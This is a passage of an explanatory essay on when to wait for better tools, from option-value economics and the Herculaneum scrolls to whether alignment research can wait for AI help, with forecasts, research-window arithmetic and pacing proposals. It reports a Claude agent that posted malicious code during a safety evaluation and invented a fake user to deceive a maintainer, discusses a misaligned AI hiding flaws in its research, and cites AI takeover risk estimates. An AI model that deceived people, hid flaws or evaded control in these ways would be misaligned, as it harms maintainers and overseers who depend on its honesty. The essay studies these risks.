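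Henry Bradford has a more practical reason to keep people working on hard problems. He fears that young people will lose the incentive to spend the years it takes to become good enough to contribute to mathematics. This is probably the best argument for continuing some direct work. Somebody has to judge whether a formal statement is the right one, and Alpöge could guide Claude only because he had spent years learning the subject. But the argument supports hard problems only as training, and students can train on problems that AI has already solved.

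Auffinger suggests choosing different questions. He has spent much of the past decade talking to biologists, and says many of their questions need new mathematics, for instance to understand complex data that change over time. He does not want mathematicians to abandon pure mathematics, but he thinks AI might make it easier to move into another field. The advice fits Bostrom's account of value, because an early answer is worth more when somebody is waiting to use it.

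The most common recommendation is to put more effort into understanding. According to The Decoder, Tao argued at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that mathematicians can't just try to solve as many problems as possible, because people must also check, explain and understand the proofs. Nicholas Williams adds that mathematicians have to work out what the good conjectures are. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the computer scientists who proposed the exponential time hypothesis, are helping to check and explain its disproof.

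This work may not stay with people either. Aaronson wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, but notes that others may be happy to leave the understanding to AI as well. Sauer warns that mathematicians who retreat to whatever currently seems distinctively human will have a shrinking role. Rubinstein wrote his 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, and had a second draft two days after the announcement, though that draft relies on thirteen statements it does not prove.

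## What if the better tool is uncertain, or early work cannot be undone?

Sequencing machines, factoring algorithms and AI provers all arrived, so we can easily work out afterwards who should have waited. People who choose in advance don't know when the tool will arrive, or whether it will. Some early work also destroys what it studies, leaving nothing for a better tool to examine.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

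In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a wilderness that a planner can develop now or later but can never restore. The planner will know more later about what the wilderness is worth, and preserving it for now keeps both choices open until then. Economists call the value of this flexibility quasi-option value. A comparison of average benefits leaves it out, though it exists even for a planner who doesn't mind risk.

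The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). Someone who plans as if each uncertain quantity were sure to equal its average will choose the irreversible course too often.

Suppose a library owns a charred ancient scroll, and reading all of it would be worth $10 million. Conservators could open it by hand today, which would recover $6 million worth of text and destroy the rest. In five years the library will find out whether a new scanner can read the whole scroll without opening it. There is a one in two chance that it can, and waiting costs $500,000.

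If the library had to commit to one method today, it should open the scroll by hand, because the scanner is worth only $5 million on average. But the library can wait to see whether the scanner works before choosing. It will get $10 million if the scanner works, and can still get $6 million by opening the scroll by hand if it doesn't. Waiting is therefore worth $8 million on average, or $7.5 million after the cost of delay, which is $1.5 million more than opening the scroll today.

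The advantage of waiting comes entirely from learning whether the scanner works. If the library waited five years and still didn't know, its best choice would be to open the scroll by hand, which would be worth $5.5 million after the delay. If the library will know by then, waiting is the better choice as long as the scanner has more than a one in eight chance of working.

Changing one number can reverse the answer. If the delay costs $2.5 million instead of $500,000, waiting is worth $5.5 million and the library should open the scroll today. The same is true if the delay costs $500,000 but the storeroom is damp and the scroll has a one in four chance of rotting within five years.

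Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel extended the argument to investments that a firm can make at any time. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), the value of a project moves up and down at random, and a firm that launches it can't get its money back. The firm should therefore wait until the project is worth clearly more than it costs. If the cost *I* is fixed, the firm should launch when the value reaches

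*V* = *I*·β/(β − 1).

The number β depends on the interest rate *r*, the share of the project's value that the firm loses for each year it waits, and σ, the size of the random yearly swings in that value. When the yearly loss equals *r*, β = ½ + √(¼ + 2*r*/σ²). With *r* at 4% and σ at 20%, β is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. McDonald and Siegel found the same factor of two for reasonable figures in their own simulations. If σ is 40% instead, the project has to be worth 3.7 times its cost. If σ is 20% but the yearly loss is 8%, the project only has to be worth 1.4 times its cost.

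When the price falls steadily, a group waits because it knows the work will get cheaper. The firm in McDonald and Siegel's model has a reason to wait even if nothing improves on average, because waiting lets it launch the project if the news is good and drop it if the news is bad.

All three papers assume that the information arrives whether or not anyone acts. A firm that can learn what a project is worth only by starting it gains no information by waiting.

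### The Herculaneum scrolls

When Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, it buried a villa in Herculaneum and charred the papyrus scrolls in its library. Diggers found the scrolls in the 1750s. The first people who tried to read them cut many in half lengthwise and scraped away the layers one by one, copying the writing on each before destroying it. Antonio Piaggio, a priest from the Vatican library, built a gentler machine that pulled scrolls open with threads, but it took years per scroll and still broke the papyrus.

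These methods did produce texts. Most of what scholars know of the philosopher Philodemus comes from scrolls that people opened by hand. Scholars had these works two centuries before anyone could have scanned them. Hundreds of other scrolls survived unopened, largely because they were too hard or too damaged to unroll.

Brent Seales, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, developed a way to read a scroll without opening it. It works as follows.

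1. Scan the scroll with X-rays from many angles to make a three-dimensional image.
2. Trace each layer of papyrus through the image and flatten it digitally.
3. Use a machine-learning program to find the ink, which is hard to see because both the ink and the burnt papyrus are mostly carbon.

In 2023 Seales and two technology investors started the Vesuvius Challenge, a contest with cash prizes for reading the scrolls. Luke Farritor, a student, found the first word, "purple", that October. In February 2024 he, Youssef Nader and Julian Schilliger won $700,000 for recovering more than 2,000 letters of a Greek text about pleasure, roughly 5% of one scroll. In May 2025 researchers read a title inside a closed scroll for the first time, identifying the work as Philodemus's *On Vices*.

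The broken scrolls helped with this too. Fragments from earlier attempts to open scrolls have ink on the surface that shows up in photographs, so researchers could scan them and train programs to recognise the same ink in X-ray images. But a few fragments were enough for that, so this use doesn't justify cutting up the remaining scrolls.

The people opening the scrolls in the 1750s could see that their methods destroyed much of the text and that the collection was large. It would have been reasonable to open a few scrolls and keep the rest unopened, even though nobody could have estimated the probability of X-ray scanning.

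### Moon samples for later laboratories

Apollo astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil from the Moon between 1969 and 1972. Scientists studied some of it right away, and NASA deliberately kept some sealed for instruments that did not exist yet.

In December 1972 the Apollo 17 astronauts Gene Cernan and Harrison Schmitt hammered two connected tubes into an old landslide on the Moon and pulled out a core of soil weighing a little over a kilogram. They sealed the lower tube in a vacuum container there. NASA opened the upper tube in November 2019 and the lower one in March 2022, after specially built equipment pierced the container and collected any gas inside.

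Before opening the tubes, researchers used X-rays to make detailed three-dimensional images of the soil, so they could find interesting fragments without disturbing the layers. Modern instruments can measure isotopes, or forms of an element with different masses, in much smaller grains than instruments could in 1972. In 2025 a team led by James Dottin of Brown University reported that volcanic material from the core contained sulphur with unusually little of the isotope sulphur-33. Scientists had expected the sulphur inside the Moon to resemble the Earth's.

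Keeping this core sealed delayed very little research, because it was about 0.3% of the material from the Moon. Early research on the other samples was very productive. Within months of the first landing, geologists had inferred from small pieces of pale rock that an ocean of molten rock once covered the Moon. If NASA had sealed all the samples until 2019, geologists would have waited fifty years for that idea.

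Some discoveries didn't need a sealed sample. In 2008 Alberto Saal and colleagues found traces of water in tiny beads of volcanic glass from Apollo 15 and 17 that NASA had stored normally. Seals matter most for gases and other material that escapes or reacts with air. For much of the collection, NASA only needed to leave some of the material unused.

### How well do people forecast better tools?

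The library in the example knew how likely its scanner was to work and when it would find out. People waiting for AI must rely on forecasts, and recent ones have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, by a little.

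The table gives some of the forecasts Todd discusses. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. The time horizon is the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI 2027* is a scenario of unusually fast progress.

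| Who | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024 | AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | September 2026, with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof |
| Most forecasters | A time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
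| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion a year |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI company leaders | Various advances within six months | Mostly within six to 18 months |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often predicted a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the same amount of progress can take a score from 10% to 20%, but he had expected about 12%.

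Todd and most other forecasters did correctly expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. He also reports that only 5.7% of work tasks involved AI at the end of 2025, not far above the 4% most people expected. So the forecasters were worse at predicting what the tool could do than how soon it would change the economy.

Famous predictions, by contrast, have tended to expect progress too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public claims about AI. Of the five claims it had settled by September, only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The other four expected too much too soon, including one that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Five claims are too few to estimate a success rate, and bold dates attract attention.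 But a planner who relies on the best-known predictions will probably wait for tools that don't arrive on time.

A predicted tool can arrive decades late. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. According to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a computer did not beat the champion until 1997, 39 years after the prediction. Simon also predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The archive collects only failures, so we can't use it to estimate how often experts are this wrong, but it shows that leading experts can be wrong by most of a career. A young player who gave up chess analysis in 1958 to wait for the machine would have been near retirement when it came.

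### Measuring the pace of a tool

Even the current speed of improvement can be hard to measure. In pretraining, language models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly they predict it, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

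In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that AI developers should use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards. METR, which evaluates AI systems, then analysed the figures for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The geometric average of the probability given to the correct token was therefore rising by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

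The cause of the faster pace matters to anyone deciding how long to wait. If OpenAI has found a faster way to improve its models, the pace may continue. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that the company was catching up. gw points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described a model from around the time of the change as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the pace should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The timing fits this explanation well, but it would also fit a lasting improvement that began with the same model.

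Measurement error may also explain part of the change. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the code sample was small, and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which the figures may not correct for. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the post, doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

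Pretraining loss also leaves out a large part of what makes a model useful. It hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of that progress came from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Someone who judged AI by its pretraining loss in 2025 would have concluded that it was barely improving.

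Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI capability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Progress on the fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, was steady throughout. In WeirdML, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on that kind of task. A group waiting for AI to do a particular job should therefore test new models on that job.

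### What a wrong doubling time costs

For the 120-month calculation with an 18-month doubling time, the waiting formula gives a wait of about 40 months before buying a computer. The next table shows, in months, what happens to a group that follows this plan if the true doubling time is different.

| True doubling time | Best wait | Finish with best wait | Finish after waiting 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
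| 6 | 23 | 31 | 41 |
| 12 | 34 | 51 | 52 |
| 18 | 40 | 66 | 66 |
| 36 | 43 | 95 | 96 |
| 60 | 28 | 115 | 116 |
| No improvement | 0 | 120 | 160 |

The finishing date depends heavily on the doubling time, but a wrong estimate of it delays the group less than one might expect. If computers improve three times as fast as expected, the group finishes ten months later than it could have. If they improve at half the expected speed, it loses almost nothing. As the doubling time increases, the best wait first gets longer, because a fast enough machine takes longer to arrive, and then gets shorter, because there is less to gain by waiting. If the doubling time is more than about 83 months, the group should start immediately.

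The main risk of waiting is that the tool never improves. Suppose there is an even chance that computers will double in speed every 18 months and an even chance that they won't improve at all. If the group has to fix its purchase date today, it should buy after about 22 months, and it will finish after 108 months on average. But if the group can find out within six months which case is true, it can decide then. If computers aren't improving, it starts at six months and finishes after 126. If they are, it waits the full 40 months and finishes after 66. The average is 96 months, a year less than if it had to fix the date today.

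Any group that is free to change its plan can keep checking in this way. If computer speed turns out to double every six months, the group will notice long before month 40 and buy earlier. A group that has dismissed its staff or signed a contract for delivery in month 40 no longer has that option.

### When a small early effort is worth making

Doing a little of the work early isn't always a good hedge against progress stopping. Suppose the group with the 120-month job spends a tenth of its money on a small computer today and the rest on a better one after 40 months. If progress continues, it finishes about a month later than if it had saved all its money. If progress stops, it finishes after 156 months instead of 160. Checking whether computers are improving protects the group far more than this small gain does.

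Early work is a better hedge when it teaches the group something they can't learn by waiting. Suppose the library has ten scrolls like the one in the example. Opening one by hand today means giving up $1.5 million on average, but it teaches the conservators to open the others more carefully, which makes each of those worth another $500,000 if the scanner fails. With nine scrolls left and an even chance of failure, the lesson is worth $2.25 million, so the library should open one. If it had only four scrolls, the lesson would be worth $750,000, and it should leave them all closed.

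For the same reason, it makes sense to do work that uses up nothing scarce, such as making a catalogue, training a few specialists or agreeing on how to measure success. This preparation lets people use the tool sooner if it comes early and begin without it if it comes late. The resources it takes must still be small compared with the harm a delay in the tool would cause, since even a small amount of preparation is wasted if nobody needs the answer.

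A deadline limits how long such a hedge can last. If the group needs the result of its 120-month calculation within 130 months, it can wait at most ten months for a faster computer. If none has appeared by then, it has to start the full job on the machine it can buy, because a small side project won't finish in time.

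## Can alignment work wait for AI that helps with it?

If dangerous AI is a long way off, there is a strong case for delaying alignment work until AI can help with it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has made that case in detail.

### Robin Hanson's case for waiting

In September 2019 Hanson said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that AI would deserve a fair amount of effort at some point, but that it was probably too early to start. He argued that nobody yet knew how advanced AI would work, how companies would sell it or how it would fit into the economy, and that people would know more later. Money saved in the meantime would also grow and pay for a larger effort. He also thought that people usually anticipate problems well when they can study a concrete design, but rarely from an abstract description.

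The interviewers suggested that early work at least builds up a field of trained people. Hanson asked them to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He argued that a field of nuclear war experts would have achieved nothing then, and that "building up a field way in advance is crazy". He also worried that if experts raised the alarm too early, the public would learn to ignore them before the problem became real.

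Hanson returned to the subject in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). He expected many competing suppliers to sell AI systems of similar ability. The systems would improve gradually, and people would fix most problems as they appeared. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them to passengers, the taxi firm would soon notice and replace it. Companies and armies already guard against coups by their own managers and officers, and liability insurance can cover much of the harm to bystanders. He saw little point in planning how to control AI long before anyone knew how it would do these jobs.

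In a 2019 discussion below Wei Dai's post *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, Hanson said a few people should keep track of the problem and warn the rest if it came close. But he thought outsiders should be wary of calls for much more than that, since most researchers want more funding for their own field.

### How much of the case depended on a distant date

Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. In the 2019 discussion, Dai quoted an estimate by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that human labour had a 15% chance of being obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them.

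Much of his argument depends on the longer timescale. At a return of 5% a year, money saved for a century grows about 130-fold, but money saved for five years grows by only 28%. The example of the year 1000 also depends on timing. If a field takes ten years to build, people can wait if they won't need it for a hundred years, but they should already have started if they will need it in five.

His other arguments don't depend on a particular date, but some now favour starting. AI systems have begun to misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so researchers no longer have to rely on abstract descriptions. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's account of a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub during a safety evaluation. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent invented another user to make the request look reasonable.

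Hanson thought the best guide to when human-level AI would arrive was the judgement of people with long experience of AI, and in 2019 he would have been very surprised to hear one of them say it was nearly here. In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who has worked on neural networks for decades, said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is closer than he had ever believed. Hanson also suggested tracking how many jobs machines take over. Todd's review of forecasts found that AI has advanced much less on that measure. But an AI system could become dangerous before it had replaced many workers, so the experts' change of mind matters more here.

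A newer version of the savings argument works over a few years instead of a century. If the cost of having AI run an experiment halves every year, a funder who waits three years can buy eight times as many experiments with the same money, even if it earns no interest. That is a good reason to wait if at least three years remain.

### If progress is sudden

For years Hanson debated the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a "foom", in which a single AI rapidly becomes so capable that nobody can stop it. Hanson thought this unlikely, but he accepted that if Yudkowsky was right, people have to do all the work beforehand, and since they can't predict the date, they have to start now.

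The disagreement was about how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few big jumps. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on one breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving next year is 0.5%. Hanson thought even that chance justified doing something. If progress consists of thousands of small steps, AI might take 10% more or less than 200 years, and the chance of it arriving next year is practically zero. He thought small steps were more likely because most innovation has worked that way. The speed of the best locomotives, for example, rose fairly smoothly.

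Hanson has so far been right about competition. The leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But many small steps can follow one another very quickly. Whether the work can wait depends on whether it can be finished in the time between a clear warning and the danger.

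Whether alignment work can wait could depend on how soon human-level AI leads to something much stronger. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, host Dwarkesh Patel and Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, debate whether that would take only about a year. Patel has been sceptical because he thinks progress depends on more computing power and on data from human experts. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan sees a different limit, because AI often has to learn unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations.

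Narayanan's limit probably slows the spread of AI through the economy more than it slows AI research, because an AI company can let its models practise on its own code and experiments. OpenAI described in September how AI was already speeding up its research, and its chief scientist said he hoped the industry would slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

Someone unsure whether AI progress will be sudden or gradual still has a reason to start early. A reader of Dai's post supposed that both were equally likely, and that gradual progress would give enough warning to attract ten times as much funding later. Under those assumptions, money spent today does the most good if progress is sudden, because later funding won't arrive in time.

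### Wei Dai's other reasons

Dai, a computer engineer, wrote his post because Hanson had claimed that foom was still the main argument for worrying about AI now. He gave four reasons that don't require one AI to take over suddenly:

1. Property rights may not protect people from AIs that are far more capable than they are, even if many AIs share that advantage.
2. Alignment may make an AI much more expensive to design and run. If the first human-level AIs are misaligned, aligned ones may never catch up.
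3. AIs may gain control of the economy slowly by their own standards but quickly by ours, before anyone has solved alignment.
4. Superintelligent AI may follow soon after human-level AI, and could manipulate what people believe and value. People would need an equally capable, aligned AI to protect them.

Any one of these could make early work worthwhile, so Hanson would have to answer all four. But the first and third mainly show that a failure would be very bad and hard to reverse. They are reasons to finish before AIs become powerful, but if powerful AIs are far off, the work might still be able to wait for decades. The second is a better argument for starting early, because a solution found after misaligned systems have spread may be unable to compete with them.

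A reader objected that nobody wants an uncontrollable AI, so developers will have to solve the basic control problem anyway. That is probably true of failures customers notice, like the missing taxis. Developers have much less commercial reason to look for faults that would show up only once an AI was powerful enough to get away with them.

Dai also questioned whether saving resources works. A researcher who does no alignment work this year can't save that time for later. A funder can save money, but Dai expected plenty of funding once the warning signs were clear, and too few qualified people to spend it on. AIs that can do research would change this, since a funder could then turn money into labour very quickly. Dai's objection still applies to any work that AI can't do well.

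### Work that people must do in sequence

In the same discussion, Hanson said that solving problems depends mostly on total resources rather than time. If so, a very large effort at the last minute could replace decades of smaller efforts.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2022 that this is false for the most important part of alignment. In his simplified example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 consist of separate pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four lines of work that take 25 years each, because each step depends on the one before. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If someone brings it two years closer, those four lines of work won't be finished in time, even if the speedup also lets researchers complete all of the other 900 person-years.

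Soares thought the theory needed to aim an AI reliably at a goal was mostly sequential, and he compared this slow work to Einstein's on general relativity. He thought that new sciences often start with slightly wrong concepts, and that it can take a new generation, trained in those concepts, to find better ones. Observing how AI models behave is easier to divide among many people working at once.

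His examples come from mathematics and physics, where this pattern is common. Engineering is easier to speed up with more people, as countries have shown in wartime. Extra teams can also help find a single breakthrough if they try different ideas. If ten independent teams each have a one in ten chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Nobody knows how much of alignment resembles relativity, so the figure of 25 years is only an illustration.

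AI weakens Soares's argument in another way. Faster workers can shorten a sequence of steps even though more workers can't, so an AI that thinks ten times as fast would finish a 25-year line of work in two and a half years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is encouraging because it came only about three months after Claude's failed attempt, but Lean could confirm that the proof was correct. Without such a check, an AI that began with a wrong concept might just build on the mistake faster.

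### Agreements take calendar time

Other work is limited by how fast people can act. AI can draft a treaty in minutes, but governments still have to trust each other enough to sign it, and inspectors have to be able to verify compliance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

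In 2026, employees of several AI companies signed a letter on the need to be able to slow AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz supports the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He argues that companies and governments will be unable to cooperate in time, or will do it much worse, unless they prepare in advance.

That groundwork has to start early, however good AI becomes at research. If an agreement takes five years to negotiate and dangerous AI is three years away, negotiations that start now will finish two years too late. Mosca's rule applies the same reasoning to encryption.

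### When the tool is also the danger

Waiting for stronger AI to help with alignment carries a risk that waiting for faster genome sequencing machines did not. The AI is also what researchers have to make safe, so the problem can become more dangerous as the tool improves.

Suppose AI multiplies the speed of alignment research by a factor that starts at 1 and doubles at a steady rate, and suppose AI becomes dangerous when the factor reaches *v*. With *t*c again standing for the critical run time, the danger arrives after *t*c·ln *v* years. Adding up the research until then gives

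*t*c·(*v* − 1)

years of work at today's speed. If *v* is 10 and the doubling time is one year, researchers have 3.3 years and do 13 years' worth of work. If the doubling time is six months, they have 1.7 years and do only 6.5 years' worth. Faster progress helped Gottbrath's group, but here it halves the amount of research that people can finish before the deadline.

More than half of those 13 years' worth of work falls in the last year, when AI is most useful and closest to being dangerous. Researchers then depend heavily on systems they may not fully trust. A misaligned AI could hide flaws in its work, so people have to make the first AIs that do research trustworthy, or learn to check their work, before relying on their help.

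AI may also speed up safety research and capabilities research by different amounts. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who studies AI strategy, uses the term "safety tax" for the resources developers must devote to keeping a technology safe. Suppose a company keeps its AI safe with 10% of its researchers on safety and 90% on capabilities. If AI makes capabilities research ten times as productive and safety research only three times, the company needs 27% of its researchers on safety to keep the same balance of results. If the speed-ups are reversed, it needs about 3%.

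Cotton-Barratt expects capabilities research to speed up first, because developers can measure capabilities more easily. He thinks the safety tax will be low for early human-level AI, which has few ways to cause a global catastrophe, and highest when AI is somewhat superintelligent. Later it should fall, as AI helps work out how to build safe systems. He isn't very confident about this, but if he is right, later AI could do much of the safety work for the most dangerous period. People would still have to make the early systems safe themselves.

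### How much research fits into the window

The research window is the period between the arrival of AI that can do useful alignment research and the arrival of AI that is dangerous if misaligned. The number of effective research years is the window's length in years multiplied by how much faster research goes with AI help.

Greenblatt gives an example he calls quite optimistic. Researchers have one year with AI that makes them three times as fast, then another with AI that makes them ten times as fast. That comes to 3 + 10 = 13 effective research years. They might lose half of this, leaving about six years, because fitting new AI into real projects takes time, safety precautions slow the AI down, and safety work is hard to accelerate.

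Other assumptions give very different results.

| Window | Speed-up | Effective years | After losing half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 3, then 10 | 13 | 6.5 |
| One year | 3 for six months, then 10 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| Three months | 10 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Three months | 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Five years | 3 | 15 | 7.5 |

Five years with the weaker AI are worth slightly more than Greenblatt's two years, and leave more time for anything that has to happen at human speed. The three-month results may be too high, because adopting a new tool takes just as long when the window is shorter. If researchers need three months to learn to use the AI well, they will get almost nothing done in a three-month window beyond their ordinary work.

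The shorter the window, the more depends on the work people finish before it opens. A year of ordinary research beforehand adds one effective year, which is 15% more in Greenblatt's example but 80% more if the window is three months at tenfold speed. Preparation that reduces the losses from a half to a quarter adds more than three effective years in Greenblatt's example but only about seven months in the three-month window.

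It can still make sense to put off a single project. Suppose a team has one big programming project that would take seven months today and ten small ones that would take six months altogether. If AI will be able to do the big project in two months when the small ones are done, the team can do the small ones first and finish all eleven in eight months.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, also describes how long the window might be under different policies: ten years with strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures the time, and two to nine months if a leading company uses only its own lead. At five times the normal speed, these windows would give 50, 5 to 15, and about 1 to 4 effective years, respectively.

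### Slowing AI to lengthen the window

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

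As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) recommends a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated the effects. Lifland (2026) gives these median delays in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

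| Measure | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and its discoveries from those six weeks can go into the later model. Alignment researchers working at five times the normal speed would get 10 to 15 days' worth of work done in the two or three extra days.

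This figure doesn't include every benefit of the delay. The people who secure and align that model still get the full six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had reached a natural gap between training runs, in which case the delay barely slowed the company down.

The 14-day wait applies to capabilities research, so alignment researchers could use a new model two weeks before capabilities researchers do. The estimates of delay leave out this advantage. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the wait lowers the safety tax as well as lengthening the window.

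Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland thinks learning to align superintelligence will take many years of slower progress, even with AI's help, and wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. In July his group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

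Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States slowed down alone and used that whole lead for alignment, researchers working at five times the normal speed would get two and a half to five years' worth of work done. That might be enough if the remaining problems are mostly engineering, but it would be far too little for one of Soares's 25-year lines of work.

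### How much time may be left

In his Toronto lectures in November 2026, Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, one of the shortest estimates. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with their own goals would "call the shots" and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military.

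Paul Christiano, speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continues at its current pace, and the risk of a takeover in that year at around 10%. He thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He said the hope is that AI systems will work out how to do this while they are rapidly improving.

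These figures are one expert's judgement, as was Hanson's estimate of a century. But someone who gives Christiano's view a tenth of the weight, and otherwise assumes no chance of superintelligence within the next year, still arrives at a 3% chance. That is about six times the 0.5% that Hanson considered high enough to justify doing something.

Christiano also wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. "I think they should stop that right now," he said (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If China can steal a company's most powerful model, the company will find it very hard to slow down later, even if it sees the model going wrong.

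## Which alignment work can AI already do cheaply?

AI agents can already do some alignment research cheaply, as long as a computer can score the result. The best evidence comes from two experiments that Anthropic ran in 2026. For both, Anthropic reported what the agents cost and compared their results with those of human researchers.

Anthropic calls these agents automated alignment researchers because they propose, run and analyse alignment experiments by themselves. In both experiments they worked on outcome-gradable tasks, whose results a program can score objectively.

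### Learning from a weaker teacher

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train systems whose work they can't fully judge. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, with two AI models. The weaker model, the teacher, labels training examples and gets some wrong. The stronger model, the student, learns from those labels. The aim is for the student to do better than its teacher, ideally as well as if every label had been correct.

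The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (*s* − *w*)/(*b* − *w*).

Here *w* is the teacher's accuracy, *s* is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and *b* is the student's accuracy after learning from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. If the student reaches 70% with the teacher's labels, the PGR is 0.5.

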